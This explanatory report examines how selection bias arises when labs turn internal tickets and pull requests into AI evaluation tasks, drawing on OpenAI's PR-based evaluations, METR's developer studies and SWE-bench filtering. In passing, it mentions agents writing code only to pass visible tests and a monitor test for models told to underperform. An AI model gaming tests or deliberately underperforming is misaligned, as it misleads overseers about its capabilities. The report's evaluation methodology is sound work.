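# Selection bias in choosing which internal tickets become AI evaluation tasks

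## How an internal ticket becomes an evaluation task

Companies that build large AI models also test how much of their own work the models could do. One way is to take a job that an employee has already finished, give an AI agent (a model that can run commands and edit files over many steps) the same starting point, and check whether it reaches a working result. The share of jobs the agent completes counts as evidence of how far AI could automate AI research and engineering. But only some of a company's work can be tested this way, and those jobs may be easier for an agent than the rest. If so, the score is too high as a measure of the company's work as a whole, even if nobody has made a mistake.

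### Tickets, pull requests and tests

Software teams track their work in tickets, each recording an item of work such as a bug report, a feature request or an experiment request. A ticket may be as short as "the data loader crashes on empty files", with a few comments from colleagues. The code is kept in a repository, a shared store that retains every earlier version. An engineer who picks up the ticket edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code that colleagues review before it is added.

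Many teams also write tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output. A test for the data loader would feed it an empty file and check that it returns an empty list instead of crashing. Tests are a large part of why past work appeals to people who build evaluations. A finished ticket already comes with a snapshot of the code before the fix, some description of what somebody wanted, and a change that colleagues accepted. If there is also a test, a program can score any number of new attempts at the same job. An evaluation task is a work item packaged this way, so that an AI agent can attempt it and an evaluator can score the result.

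OpenAI uses its own work for safety reasons. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm, covers AI self-improvement as well as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for self-improvement at the equivalent of a capable mid-career research engineer. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) Exam-style questions are poor evidence about that threshold. In the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported near-perfect scores on coding questions from its own job interviews, but cautioned that such questions take about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes a month to more than a year. Code that employees wrote for real projects seems much closer to the job. It is also private, so its solutions are less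 likely to be in a model's training data than fixes for bugs in public projects.

### The OpenAI PRs evaluation

OpenAI has publicly described an evaluation called "OpenAI PRs" (short for pull requests), whose stated aim is to find out if and when models can automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer. Each task starts from an employee's pull request. According to OpenAI, evaluators set the repository back to a branch from before the change and give the agent a written prompt describing the required changes. The agent edits the files with command-line tools and Python. Hidden unit tests, each of which checks one small piece of code, then grade the edits, and the attempt succeeds only if every test for that task passes. People wrote the prompts and the tests, along with some hints whose use OpenAI doesn't explain. The agent has no web access because OpenAI worried that its internal code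 might leak.

The tests stay hidden for a simple reason. An agent that could read them could write code that passes them and does nothing else.

In the data-loader example, the agent would get the repository as it stood before the fix and a paragraph asking for an empty list whenever a file is empty. The employee may have spent most of the time finding out that empty files caused the crash, but the agent would get that finding in the prompt. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that agents can carry out changes somebody has already worked out, which is less than a research engineer does. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), a small benchmark on 12 public GitHub issues, reports a similar limit on its own results. A test on past issues can show whether a given procedure changes a pass into a fail or the reverse, but it cannot support broad claims about engineering time, coordination or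 defects in live products.

OpenAI had run the evaluation on o1 and GPT-4o before April 2025, when o3 scored 44% and o4-mini scored 39%. In August, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) placed the two gpt-oss models two percentage points below o4-mini. For later models, OpenAI gave only comparisons in the text and put the figures in charts. It reported in November 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had set a new high among its models, and in December that GPT-5.2-Codex had matched GPT-5.2 Thinking.

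In February 2026, OpenAI reported GPT-5.3-Codex's results on a benchmark with a new name, Monorepo-Bench (a monorepo is one large repository that holds the code of many projects). OpenAI describes the procedure in almost the same words as before, but it now calls the tasks "pull-request style contributions", whereas it earlier said it took them directly from internal pull requests. It doesn't explain whether these are the old tasks under a new name, a new selection, or tasks written to resemble pull requests. GPT-5.3-Codex performed close to the GPT-5.2 models. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly higher than its comparison models, and OpenAI reported the same of GPT-5.5 in April.

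In July 2026, with GPT-5.6, OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench from its self-improvement tests because it was "becoming saturated", meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the benchmark was getting worse at distinguishing better models from worse ones. The replacement suite tests models on speeding up the training of a small language model, writing low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, and debugging. The debugging evaluation, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.5, uses 41 real bugs from internal research experiments, and experienced researchers had needed hours to days to fix them. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%. By September 2026, OpenAI reported 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI still used Monorepo-Bench in the September card, but only as a set of 50 tasks for testing whether a monitor can catch a model that was told to underperform.

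OpenAI judged in September that GPT-6 Astra still fell short of the High threshold for self-improvement. So models had been running out of room to improve on the retired evaluation, which used replicated pull requests, while the company thought they could not yet match a mid-career research engineer. Some gap of this kind would appear however OpenAI had picked the tasks, since carrying out a change is only part of the job. A set with too many easy tasks would widen the gap, but the published record doesn't show how much of it comes from task selection.

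### What OpenAI discloses about the choice of tasks

These cards explain a fair amount about how a task runs but very little about how it was chosen. OpenAI states where the tasks came from, who wrote the prompts and tests, and what counts as a pass. It doesn't state how many tasks OpenAI PRs contained, which teams or years the pull requests came from, who picked them, what ruled a pull request out, or how many were dropped. The September 2026 card gives a count of 50 tasks for Monorepo-Bench but doesn't indicate whether they are the whole benchmark or a sample from it.

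In the same documents, OpenAI says more about how it chose tasks from public benchmarks. According to the December 2025 addendum, it ran 30 of the 75 machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench, chosen for interest and variety from those under 50 gigabytes and ten hours. It used ten papers from PaperBench, a test of replicating published AI research, each needing less than ten gigabytes of outside data. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges in a security benchmark because it had trouble moving the rest onto its own systems. These rules show that tasks can be left out for ordinary reasons, such as too much data or software that won't run. Similar reasons probably shaped the internal sets. OpenAI can't publish the internal tasks because they are secret, but it could publish a count of candidates and a list of reasons for rejection without revealing much about the code.

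### The chain from work to task

No lab's records are open for inspection, so this section uses an invented example to show where selection happens. Suppose a research engineer spends two weeks on six things: fixing the data loader, finding out why a large training run has started to go wrong, making a results page less confusing, changing a default setting after a discussion in a chat channel, repairing an old script, and talking a colleague out of a pointless experiment.

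1. All work. This is everything the team does, all six items included. The shares of different types of work in everything a team does over a stated period are its work mix.
2. Recorded work. The conversation about the pointless experiment left no ticket, so it disappears here, although it may have saved more time than anything else that fortnight.
3. The candidate list. These are the work items that evaluators consider before they apply any filter. They may pull items from the records by a search, or rely on nomination, which means that staff choose or suggest items. Nobody thinks of the old script.
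4. Well-specified and automatically checkable items. A ticket is well-specified if a competent outsider can tell from it what counts as done. It is automatically checkable if a program, usually a set of tests, can score the result without human judgement. "Make the results page less confusing" fails on both counts.
5. Items that an agent can run without the cluster or colleagues. The cluster is the large shared computing system on which a lab trains and serves its models, and nobody can diagnose the failing training run without access to it. The change of default setting depends on team context, knowledge that colleagues hold in chats or in habit and that nobody wrote in the ticket. The items that remain are self-contained: an agent can do them with only the files, tools and text that come with the task.
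6. The final set. Evaluators throw out near-duplicates and tasks whose tests give different results from one run to the next, and they stop when they have enough. The data-loader fix gets in.

Real proportions may differ greatly from one in six, and a lab may apply several of these filters at once or in another order. OpenAI PRs, for instance, started from pull requests, so it could include only work that had ended in a proposed code change. This excluded investigations that ended in an explanation and experiments that someone abandoned.

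Items from the full record of work that are included in the evaluation are kept tickets, and the rest are dropped tickets. The retention rate is the share of items kept, either overall or for one type of work. Selection introduces bias when retention rates differ between types of work, or when simpler tickets within one type are kept more often than messy ones. A low retention rate is not a problem by itself, because 50 tasks chosen at random can represent thousands of tickets.

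### Sound tasks, unrepresentative set

A restaurant owner who wants to know whether the wait for a table is too long might ask diners as they pay the bill. Most will say the wait was fine, because the people who found it unbearable left before they ordered. The average is wrong even though every answer is honest. This is selection bias, an error that arises when the way items get into a sample is connected with what one is trying to measure.

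Evaluations built from tickets are meant to measure whether an AI agent can do the work, so selection distorts the score only if agents succeed at kept and dropped tickets at different rates. OpenAI's results make such a difference plausible. When OpenAI sorted its research bugs by a rough estimate of how long an experienced researcher would have needed, GPT-5.5 was less reliable on the longer ones. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 internal problems that each held up a major project for at least a day. The best result OpenAI reported on it in March 2026 was 8.33%, though OpenAI later found that some of the problems were unsolvable under test conditions. Scores on one company's past work can evidently vary a great deal depending on which items someone picks. Score inflation is the success rate on kept tickets minus the success rate on the whole work mix, and its size depends on how unequally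 the filters remove easy and hard tickets. It can be negative, for example when evaluators lower the score by throwing out every trivial one-line change.

Selection bias is easy to confuse with badly made tasks, such as those whose tests reject correct solutions or whose descriptions leave out something the test demands. OpenAI reported that the grading was wrong on a minority of the tasks in OpenAI PRs, and that earlier models might have scored one to five percentage points higher with the grading fixed. Inspecting tasks one at a time will reveal such faults but not selection bias, because the evidence for selection bias lies in the tickets that never became tasks. The data-loader task and 49 others like it could all have clear prompts and fair tests, and the set would still contain no failing training runs.

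Removing bad tasks can make the set less representative. SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of GitHub issues taken from an older benchmark. People checked the issues for wrong grading, vague problem statements and tests that were too narrow, which makes a score on the remaining issues more trustworthy. But real engineers get vague requests all the time, and a lab that deletes every vague task as defective won't know how its model handles them.

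## Listing the work and gathering candidates

Nobody can judge whether a set of tasks is representative before deciding what it should represent. "The share of our work that AI can do" could mean the share of all research work, of all tickets, or of the jobs people would hand to an agent. The same agent can score very differently on each.

### Choosing what the score stands for

Suppose the research engineer from the earlier example spent four days of the two weeks on the failing training run, two on the results page, two on the old script, one on the data loader, half a day on the default setting, and half a day talking a colleague out of a pointless experiment. An agent attempts all six items and succeeds only at the data loader and the old script, which is 33% of the work. Five of the items had tickets, so the agent has done 40% of the tickets. If the engineer would have delegated only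 those two jobs, it has done 100% of the delegated work. Counting days instead of items gives 30%, 32% and 100%.

None of these figures is wrong. A lab needs the figure for all work to judge whether AI could replace its engineers, and the figure for delegated work to judge whether its agents are reliable enough for daily use. The case for using tickets is weaker because hardly anyone cares about tickets for their own sake, and their main attraction is that somebody has already listed them.

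OpenAI has goals of both kinds. Its High threshold for self-improvement refers to a mid-career research engineer, whose job would include all six items. But in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached a different goal, an automated "research intern". This is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The goal is close to the delegated-work target because somebody else chooses and defines an intern's tasks. OpenAI therefore did not contradict itself by announcing an automated intern in the same month that it judged GPT-6 Astra to be below the High threshold.

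Delegated work is an awkward target because it changes with the models. People delegate what they think an agent can manage, so they give better agents harder jobs, and the success rate on delegated work could stay flat while the agents get much better. The work that people keep changes too. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort as automation advances. A task set built from last year's tickets may therefore overrepresent work that agents have since taken over, which is a good reason to record the date of any work mix.

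The lab also has to decide how much each item counts. Counting tickets gives a one-line fix the same weight as a month of investigation. Counting hours solves that problem but gives very little weight to short decisions that matter a lot. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work for the research group Epoch AI. Six stressed that planning and coming up with hypotheses were extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that these took little dedicated time. One pointed out that a badly chosen topic hurts the whole project. An agent that did all the coding but none of the planning could score very well by hours and still leave the team dependent on people for direction. Nobody has a good way to weight items by importance, so it is probably sensible to count hours and report planning separately.

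### Work that leaves no ticket

A ticket log is an incomplete starting list if the target is all research work. Planning often happens in conversation, and the interesting decision has been made by the time someone opens a ticket. A researcher who tries an idea for an afternoon and drops it may never record it. When a training run breaks at night, the people on duty fix it first and write about it later, if at all. Advice in a chat channel can save a colleague a week without anyone thinking of it as an item of work.

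Owen's interviews support parts of this picture. Six of the eight participants brought up the importance of communication, and they mostly described informal collaboration within a project, with papers and documentation often an afterthought. One said that much of the job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which wouldn't appear in a typical research paper. Another kept a spreadsheet by hand to organise training jobs. People working on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate activity, while those on large experiments described it as a serious challenge. So two teams in the same lab could have ticket logs with very different gaps. Eight interviews from 2024 can't show how big the gaps are now, and only three of the participants worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs.

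*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much work is missing from trackers. It describes a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced developers listed real work they wanted to do on open-source projects (projects whose code is public). About half of the items weren't in the project's own tracker as formal issues, as tickets are usually called in such projects, and METR had to keep track of them separately. Some might have become formal issues later, and a company with managers and deadlines may keep better records than volunteers do. Still, these were mature projects with strict standards, and sampling only from their trackers would have missed about half of the work in the trial.

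AI is also changing where work gets recorded. OpenAI reported that posts were declining in one of the main internal channels where its researchers ask other teams for technical help, and as far as it knew, the questions hadn't moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The questions are presumably going to agents. If so, evaluators will find less of this work in tickets and chat every month, and transcripts of agent sessions will contain more of it.

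### Comparing the list with a taxonomy

Gaps in a list are hard to notice just by reading it. A taxonomy helps because it lists types of work independently of the tickets. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks in each, but its entries are too general here. For computer and information research scientists, the first task listed is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could cover almost anything on the engineer's list.

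Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed version for companies that develop the most advanced models, with more than 60 tasks grouped into six phases. The table lists each phase with an invented example. The last column is a guess about what a typical lab would have on record.

| Phase | What it covers | Example | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Talking a colleague out of a pointless experiment | A chat message or nothing |
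| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Working out how to test an idea on a small model first | A document, sometimes a ticket |
| Build | Code and datasets | Fixing the data loader | A ticket, a pull request, often a test |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | Finding out why a large training run is going wrong | System logs, chat, perhaps an incident report |
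| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside research | Deciding whether a small improvement is just noise | A notebook or a chart |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Commenting on another team's plan | Comments, slides, meetings |

To use the taxonomy, evaluators assign each candidate to a phase, or preferably to one of the detailed tasks, and see which rows stay empty. Epoch AI divides the Run phase into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping the service that delivers models to users reliable. If candidates were assigned only to phases, ten tickets about serving models would seem to cover Run even with no failing training run among them. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, so its task list should separate types of work on which agents' success differs.

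Epoch AI uses the word "streetlighting" for extrapolating from whatever is easiest to measure. Its staff also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. Evaluators could use these ratings as a second check. If nearly every candidate belongs to a task rated 4, the list probably leans towards easy work. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective, though, and they reflect what models could do in June 2026.

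Epoch AI built the taxonomy from a literature review and brainstorming, presents it as a first attempt, and asks readers to report missing tasks. A type of work that nobody thought of will be missing from both the taxonomy and the candidate list, so comparing them won't reveal the gap. The taxonomy also doesn't give the share of time each task takes, so it can show that a list has no planning tasks but not how much planning it should include.

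OpenAI used Epoch AI's taxonomy to sort the tokens (small chunks of text) that its coding agents produced for its research organisation, and compared January with August 2026. In January the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of the agents' output.

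A task set that matched the agents' output would have almost no high-level planning. It could be a fair sample of delegated work and still miss something that most of Owen's interviewees considered vital. The data don't show that planning is a minimal part of research at OpenAI, because they cover only what agents wrote, not what people did themselves. Tokens are also a poor measure of effort, since an agent can produce thousands of lines of code for a routine job, while a decision about which experiment to run next may fit in a sentence.

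### Random draws and automatic extraction

Once a lab has chosen a target and has some idea of the gaps in its records, it can gather candidates by drawing tickets at random, using a program to select tickets that fit a rule, or asking staff to nominate them.

A random draw is the simplest to interpret. Suppose a log holds 2,000 tickets from one quarter and evaluators draw 100 of them. They turn 15 into working tasks and record why the other 85 failed. They now know that roughly 15% of the log is usable, give or take about seven percentage points, and they have 85 documented examples of what the evaluation leaves out. If staff had suggested the same 15 tasks, nobody could tell whether those tasks represented most of the log or only a small part of it.

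Most of the effort in a random draw goes into tickets that never become tasks. Random draws can also miss rare kinds of tickets. If one ticket in a hundred concerns a live incident, a draw of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. The draw also depends on how people split up their work. A team that breaks one migration of old code into 20 tickets gives that job 20 chances of selection, while four days spent investigating a training run may get only one. A draw that is fair as a sample of tickets can therefore be a poor sample of working time.

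In automatic extraction, a program searches the records for items that fit a rule, such as every pull request from the past year that colleagues accepted and that links to a ticket. This takes little effort, works on a large scale, and doesn't depend on anyone's memory or pride. Anyone with access can also read the rule and run it again. But the rule can filter out work before anyone has looked at it, as the restriction to pull requests did in OpenAI PRs. Evaluators who then draw at random from the extracted items will get a fair sample of pull requests, which they may be tempted to describe as a fair sample of all the work.

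Candidates can come from sources other than pull requests. If OpenAI can sort its agents' output by type of work, a lab could do the same for chat threads, incident reports and agent transcripts, and take candidates from each. Transcripts preserve what the person asked for before anyone knew the answer, including the vagueness, which tickets often don't. But a transcript exists only because someone decided to use an agent, so a candidate list made from transcripts can at best represent delegated work. Some delegated work may also be missing, as OpenAI notes that its own usage figures cover most but not all use of coding agents.

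### What people nominate

Nomination is the only one of these methods that can find work with no written trace. If the engineer never mentions the conversation about the pointless experiment, no search will find it. Staff also know things that records don't contain, such as which simple-looking ticket took three weeks. A lab that wants candidates for Decide or Communicate will probably have to ask people.

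But people remember some jobs more readily than others. Asked for good examples from the past year, an engineer is likely to think of jobs with a clear beginning and a satisfying end, such as the data-loader fix. They will probably leave out the two days on the results page, which ended with a version that only some colleagues liked, and the experiment that petered out in March. Nobody seems to have measured this effect directly in nominations for AI evaluations, but it's plausible. It would usually raise scores, since tidy jobs are also easier for an agent to finish.

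Pride can bias the candidate list toward unusually hard bugs. Engineers who hear that a company wants to test its best model may suggest the hardest bug they ever solved, because it is flattering to have solved a problem that the model can't, and a routine fix hardly seems worth mentioning. A list of such bugs would understate how well the model does ordinary work.

Confidentiality also limits which work people nominate. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (2026) summarises a WIRED report about contractors whom OpenAI asked to supply real work from their past and present jobs. The work was for testing AI across many occupations, not for evaluating AI research, but the contractors were clearly nominating tasks. Before uploading anything, they had to remove personal information and confidential material, including internal strategy and details of unreleased products. A spreadsheet may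 still make sense without the names, but a memo about whether to cancel an unreleased product probably won't make sense without the confidential details, so a careful contractor will pick something else. Staff who nominate work inside a lab can share more with one another, but a team on a secret project may still prefer to keep its tickets to itself. Secret work is probably more recent and closer to the decisions that matter most, though it's hard to guess whether it is easier or harder for an agent than other work.

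The same procedure shows how a submission form can exclude some kinds of work. According to eWeek, each submission needed a request, such as instructions from a manager, and a deliverable, the file the person produced in response. This is reasonable because evaluators need something to give the model and something to compare its answer with. But the form leaves out work that nobody requested and work that ended in a decision to do nothing. OpenAI also allowed realistic invented examples, which could fill some of these gaps but wouldn't be real work.

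Some items take much more effort to write up than others. The data-loader ticket needs a paragraph. To explain the failing training run, the engineer would have to describe the run, find the logs, reconstruct what people believed on each day, and leave out the answer. Busy people will write up the data-loader ticket instead. METR's 2025 trial kept the effort low. According to Becker and colleagues, developers supplied a short description of each issue, a label, two time estimates and two ratings of their own expertise. They needed at least ten issues, and METR paid for up to two hours spent on making the list, or 12 minutes per issue for a list of ten. An evaluation that asks nominators for a full prompt and a set of tests requires far more work, so it discourages complicated items far more strongly.

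The last influence is what nominators believe about AI. They may leave out a ticket to save everybody's time because they think an agent has no hope of solving it, or because they think the agent would obviously solve it and the result would be boring. These guesses are especially troublesome because they concern what the evaluation should measure. If staff leave out everything they expect an agent to fail at, the score will mostly confirm their expectations. How people act on such guesses depends on what they stand to gain or lose, and the best evidence of this is METR's experience with its second study of developers.

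### How developers chose issues for METR's studies

METR's 2025 trial tested whether AI tools made experienced developers faster. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer made a list of issues, and a simulated coin toss determined for nearly every issue whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 issues and took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Because the tools dated from early 2025, that result is now mainly of historical interest, and how the issues got onto the lists matters more here.

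METR wanted ordinary work and, by the standards of the field, got it. Developers who finished the study described their issues as completely standard. But METR had asked them to split larger issues, where possible, into pieces of no more than two hours, and one developer said the tasks were the usual ones "but sampled from the small end." The lists also left out reviewing other people's pull requests and discussing designs, which are part of a maintainer's job but don't resolve an issue. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that all this may have made the issues better scoped and more clearly defined than the developers' average work.

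Whoever splits an issue does part of the design by deciding where one piece ends and the next begins. If an eight-hour issue becomes four two-hour issues, the list shows four clear items but omits the work of dividing the original. An agent that could complete each piece might still have failed at the original issue.

Developers later dropped 24 issues deliberately, 11 of them because they had turned out to be too hard. Five were no longer relevant, and someone else had already done three. Because the study compares work with and without AI, Becker and colleagues checked whether developers had dropped issues because they weren't allowed to use AI, and found no sign of it. But a task set built from the completed issues would still lose all 11 that proved too hard, about one for every 22 completed. Finished tickets alone wouldn't show how many such issues were missing. METR has a count because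 developers listed their issues before they started work.

Randomisation makes the issues done with AI comparable to those done without it, so the 19% is a fair estimate for the issues on the lists. But it doesn't make the lists representative of all the developers' work.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. By then AI tools had become much better and many developers disliked working without them. METR (2026) reported in February that between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others declined to join the study. Some were less likely to complete tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer completed none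 of those.

The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. If 40% of developers each withheld a tenth of their work, 4% of the total would be missing, and if they each withheld half, 20% would be. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, but it doesn't give a share of tasks, which would be hard to estimate without a list of the work developers left out.

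Withholding probably made AI seem less useful than it was. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change since early 2025. It attributes the withholding mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, and partly to its own pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour.

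If both sets of issues were turned into tasks for an agent, the first set's leaning towards small, clearly scoped work should raise the score. The second set lacks many of the jobs that AI speeds up most, which should lower it, although an agent that makes a person much faster can't necessarily finish the job alone. The same organisation recruited the same kind of people and asked them for the same kind of list. Mostly the tools, the pay, and how unpleasant it would be to lose the coin toss had changed. Evaluators therefore can't assume that nomination always inflates a score, or measure the effect once and reuse the figure a year later.

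METR is considering several remedies, including higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and a return to fixed tasks that developers do with or without AI. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding items they dislike, but METR would then have to choose the tasks itself. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects more selection bias in who takes part, presumably because even fewer people would risk having to work without AI.

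### Selecting for difficulty in OpenAI-Proof Q&A

A lab can also deliberately ask for hard problems. OpenAI-Proof Q&A, for example, contains 20 internal problems that each held up a major project. Each took a team at the company more than a day to solve, hence the name. According to OpenAI, some of them influenced the outcome of large training runs and product launches. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether staff nominated the problems or evaluators found them in incident records, but the selection resembles what a lab would get by asking its teams what had held them up.

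The model has to diagnose and explain what went wrong. The problem might be an unexpected drop in performance, strange measurements during training, or a subtle bug in the code. The model works in a container, an isolated computing environment, with access to the code and files from the original runs. OpenAI scores the model by pass@1, the success rate when it gets a single attempt.

Models have done badly on this evaluation. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex performed on par with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The best result from March 2026 was 8.33%. Each problem is worth five percentage points, so that score equals about 1.7 correct answers and is presumably an average over several attempts at each problem. Some of the problems were unsolvable, so the highest possible score was below 100%.

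Almost a year before that March result, the older o3 had scored 44% on OpenAI PRs. Both sets come from real work at the same company, yet a reader would get a very different idea of how much of that work AI could do depending on which one they saw. Selection can't explain all of the difference, because the tasks also take different forms. On OpenAI PRs an agent gets a description of the change and writes the code, whereas on OpenAI-Proof Q&A it gets an unexplained problem and has to find the cause. But the form of the task depends partly on which items a lab collects, since pull requests mostly provide changes to make and delays mostly provide causes to find.

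A one-day delay is an imperfect sign of difficulty for an AI system. A team may lose a day waiting for a test run to finish, or because the one person who understood the code was on holiday. An agent with access to all the files might solve such a problem easily. The low scores suggest that most of the 20 weren't like that, but another lab using the same rule could get a much easier set.

It also isn't clear how much weight these problems deserve. A score from a set made up entirely of major bottlenecks will be far too low as an estimate of performance on the average ticket, but such a set may represent what holds research back better than hundreds of routine fixes would. Before anyone could combine scores on bottlenecks with scores on routine tickets, OpenAI would need to publish how often such delays occur and how much working time they take up.

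Even this set probably leaves out the hardest cases. To grade an explanation, evaluators need to know the right one, so the set can include only problems whose cause somebody eventually found. If a training run goes wrong for a week, then recovers after a restart and nobody learns why, evaluators have no answer to grade against.

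## Keeping only tickets that are well-specified and automatically checkable

Evaluators can't use a ticket unless they can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Having experts judge every attempt is slow and expensive, especially for a lab that wants to rerun the evaluation on each new model. So evaluators mostly keep tickets that a program can score, which for coding work nearly always means tickets that came with tests.

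### The fail-to-pass rule

The usual rule comes from SWE-bench, a public 2023 benchmark built from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task has two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, and catch solutions that break something else. As in OpenAI PRs, the agent can't see the tests and has to pass them all.

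To find out whether a ticket qualifies, evaluators replay its history. For the data-loader fix, they would do the following:

1. They split the engineer's pull request into test files and everything else.
2. They restore the repository to its state before the change, add only the test files, and run all the tests. The new test feeds the loader an empty file, the loader crashes, and the test fails.
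3. They add the rest of the pull request and run the tests again. The new test now passes, so the ticket has a fail-to-pass test.
4. They check that every test that passed in step 2 still passes.
5. They repeat the runs and drop the ticket if the results vary, since a test that fails at random would also grade agents at random. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, ran every candidate three times for this reason.

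Requiring at least one fail-to-pass test prevents an agent that does nothing from getting full marks. But a ticket can meet this requirement only if someone made a code change that altered the program's behavior and someone wrote a test that detects the difference.

### Work that can't meet the rule

An exploratory experiment might show that a different mix of training data doesn't help. That result may save the lab a lot of computing time, but no test failed before the experiment and passed after it. Design work has the same problem because it ends in a plan. Documentation ends in prose, which is hard for a program to judge, as METR's *Research Update* pointed out in August 2025. An investigation that ends in an explanation leaves the code unchanged. Of the six phases in Epoch AI's taxonomy, only Build regularly produces code changes with tests, so a task set that follows this rule will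 probably contain little from the other five, however carefully evaluators gathered the candidates.

Some code changes fail the rule too. A slow function and a fast one return the same answer, so a test that checks the answer passes on both. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied performance fixes that coding agents wrote for public projects. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with fixes the maintainers had accepted already passed on the unfixed code. The sample is small, but the problem is serious for AI labs, where making training faster is valuable work. A program can check such work by timing the code, and OpenAI's newer self-improvement tests include speeding up the training of a small model, but this work doesn't fit a rule based on tests that pass or fail.

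A test for a new feature may call a function that doesn't exist yet, which can stop the whole program from building. Most pipelines treat a failed build as an error and discard the item, so they can lose new features for a purely technical reason. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) instead counts certain build failures as the "fail" in fail-to-pass. In a sample of 488 of its tasks, 38.5% of the linked issues were feature requests, compared with about 9% in SWE-bench. The two benchmarks also use different projects and programming languages, so the rule change doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a lab that finds few new features in its task set should check its build logs before concluding that features can't be tested.

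The rule also excludes every ticket for which the right response is to leave the code alone. Real ticket logs contain many of these, such as duplicates and reports of bugs that someone has already fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 public issues, applied the correct fix in advance, and gave agents the original bug reports. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

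The same study suggests that leaving out such tickets doesn't greatly inflate scores for the two models it examined most closely. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left already-fixed code alone 65% of the time and resolved 72% of real issues. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 60.5% and 60.8%. The instructions mattered much more. When instructed to edit the code, GPT-5.4 mini left already-fixed code alone only 36.5% of the time, while it resolved 69% of real issues. When the prompt describes the required change, as in OpenAI PRs, the agent knows that a change is needed, so the evaluation can't show whether it would edit code that is already fixed.

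### How many pull requests survive

Badertdinov and colleagues built tasks for training coding agents from public GitHub projects and published a count for each stage. These counts show how the same filters work at a very large scale, though they can't substitute for a lab's internal figures.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Share kept from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | |
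| Contains tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| Also has a linked issue | 805,598 | 9% |
| Comes from a suitable repository | 583,809 | 72% |
| Runs, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7% |
| Has a clear enough issue text | 33,049 | 80% |
| Gives the same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. This low rate does not by itself show severe selection bias, because the stages remove work for very different reasons, some of which have little to do with what the work was like.

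The requirement for tests removed almost 21 million pull requests. This filter probably favours one kind of work over another, because people write tests much more readily for some changes than for others.

The requirement for a linked issue removed 91% of what remained. Evaluators want an issue because it describes the problem in words written before the solution existed. But developers often fix something without opening an issue first, so the requirement partly selects for record-keeping. Badertdinov and colleagues showed this by releasing more than 120,000 further tasks without linked issues, which they describe as a larger but lower-confidence resource. A language model wrote the problem descriptions for these tasks. In a check of 509 descriptions, 23% revealed some detail of the implementation, but only 2.4% revealed the solution outright.

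The number of pull requests fell from 583,809 to 41,349 partly because some had no fail-to-pass test and partly because others came from projects that the automatic setup couldn't get running. Each repository got one setup attempt, and only about 20% of those attempts worked. Causes of failure included wrong tool versions, missing system libraries, and private credentials. Each project also had to run in one container, which ruled out systems that need several services or distributed hardware.

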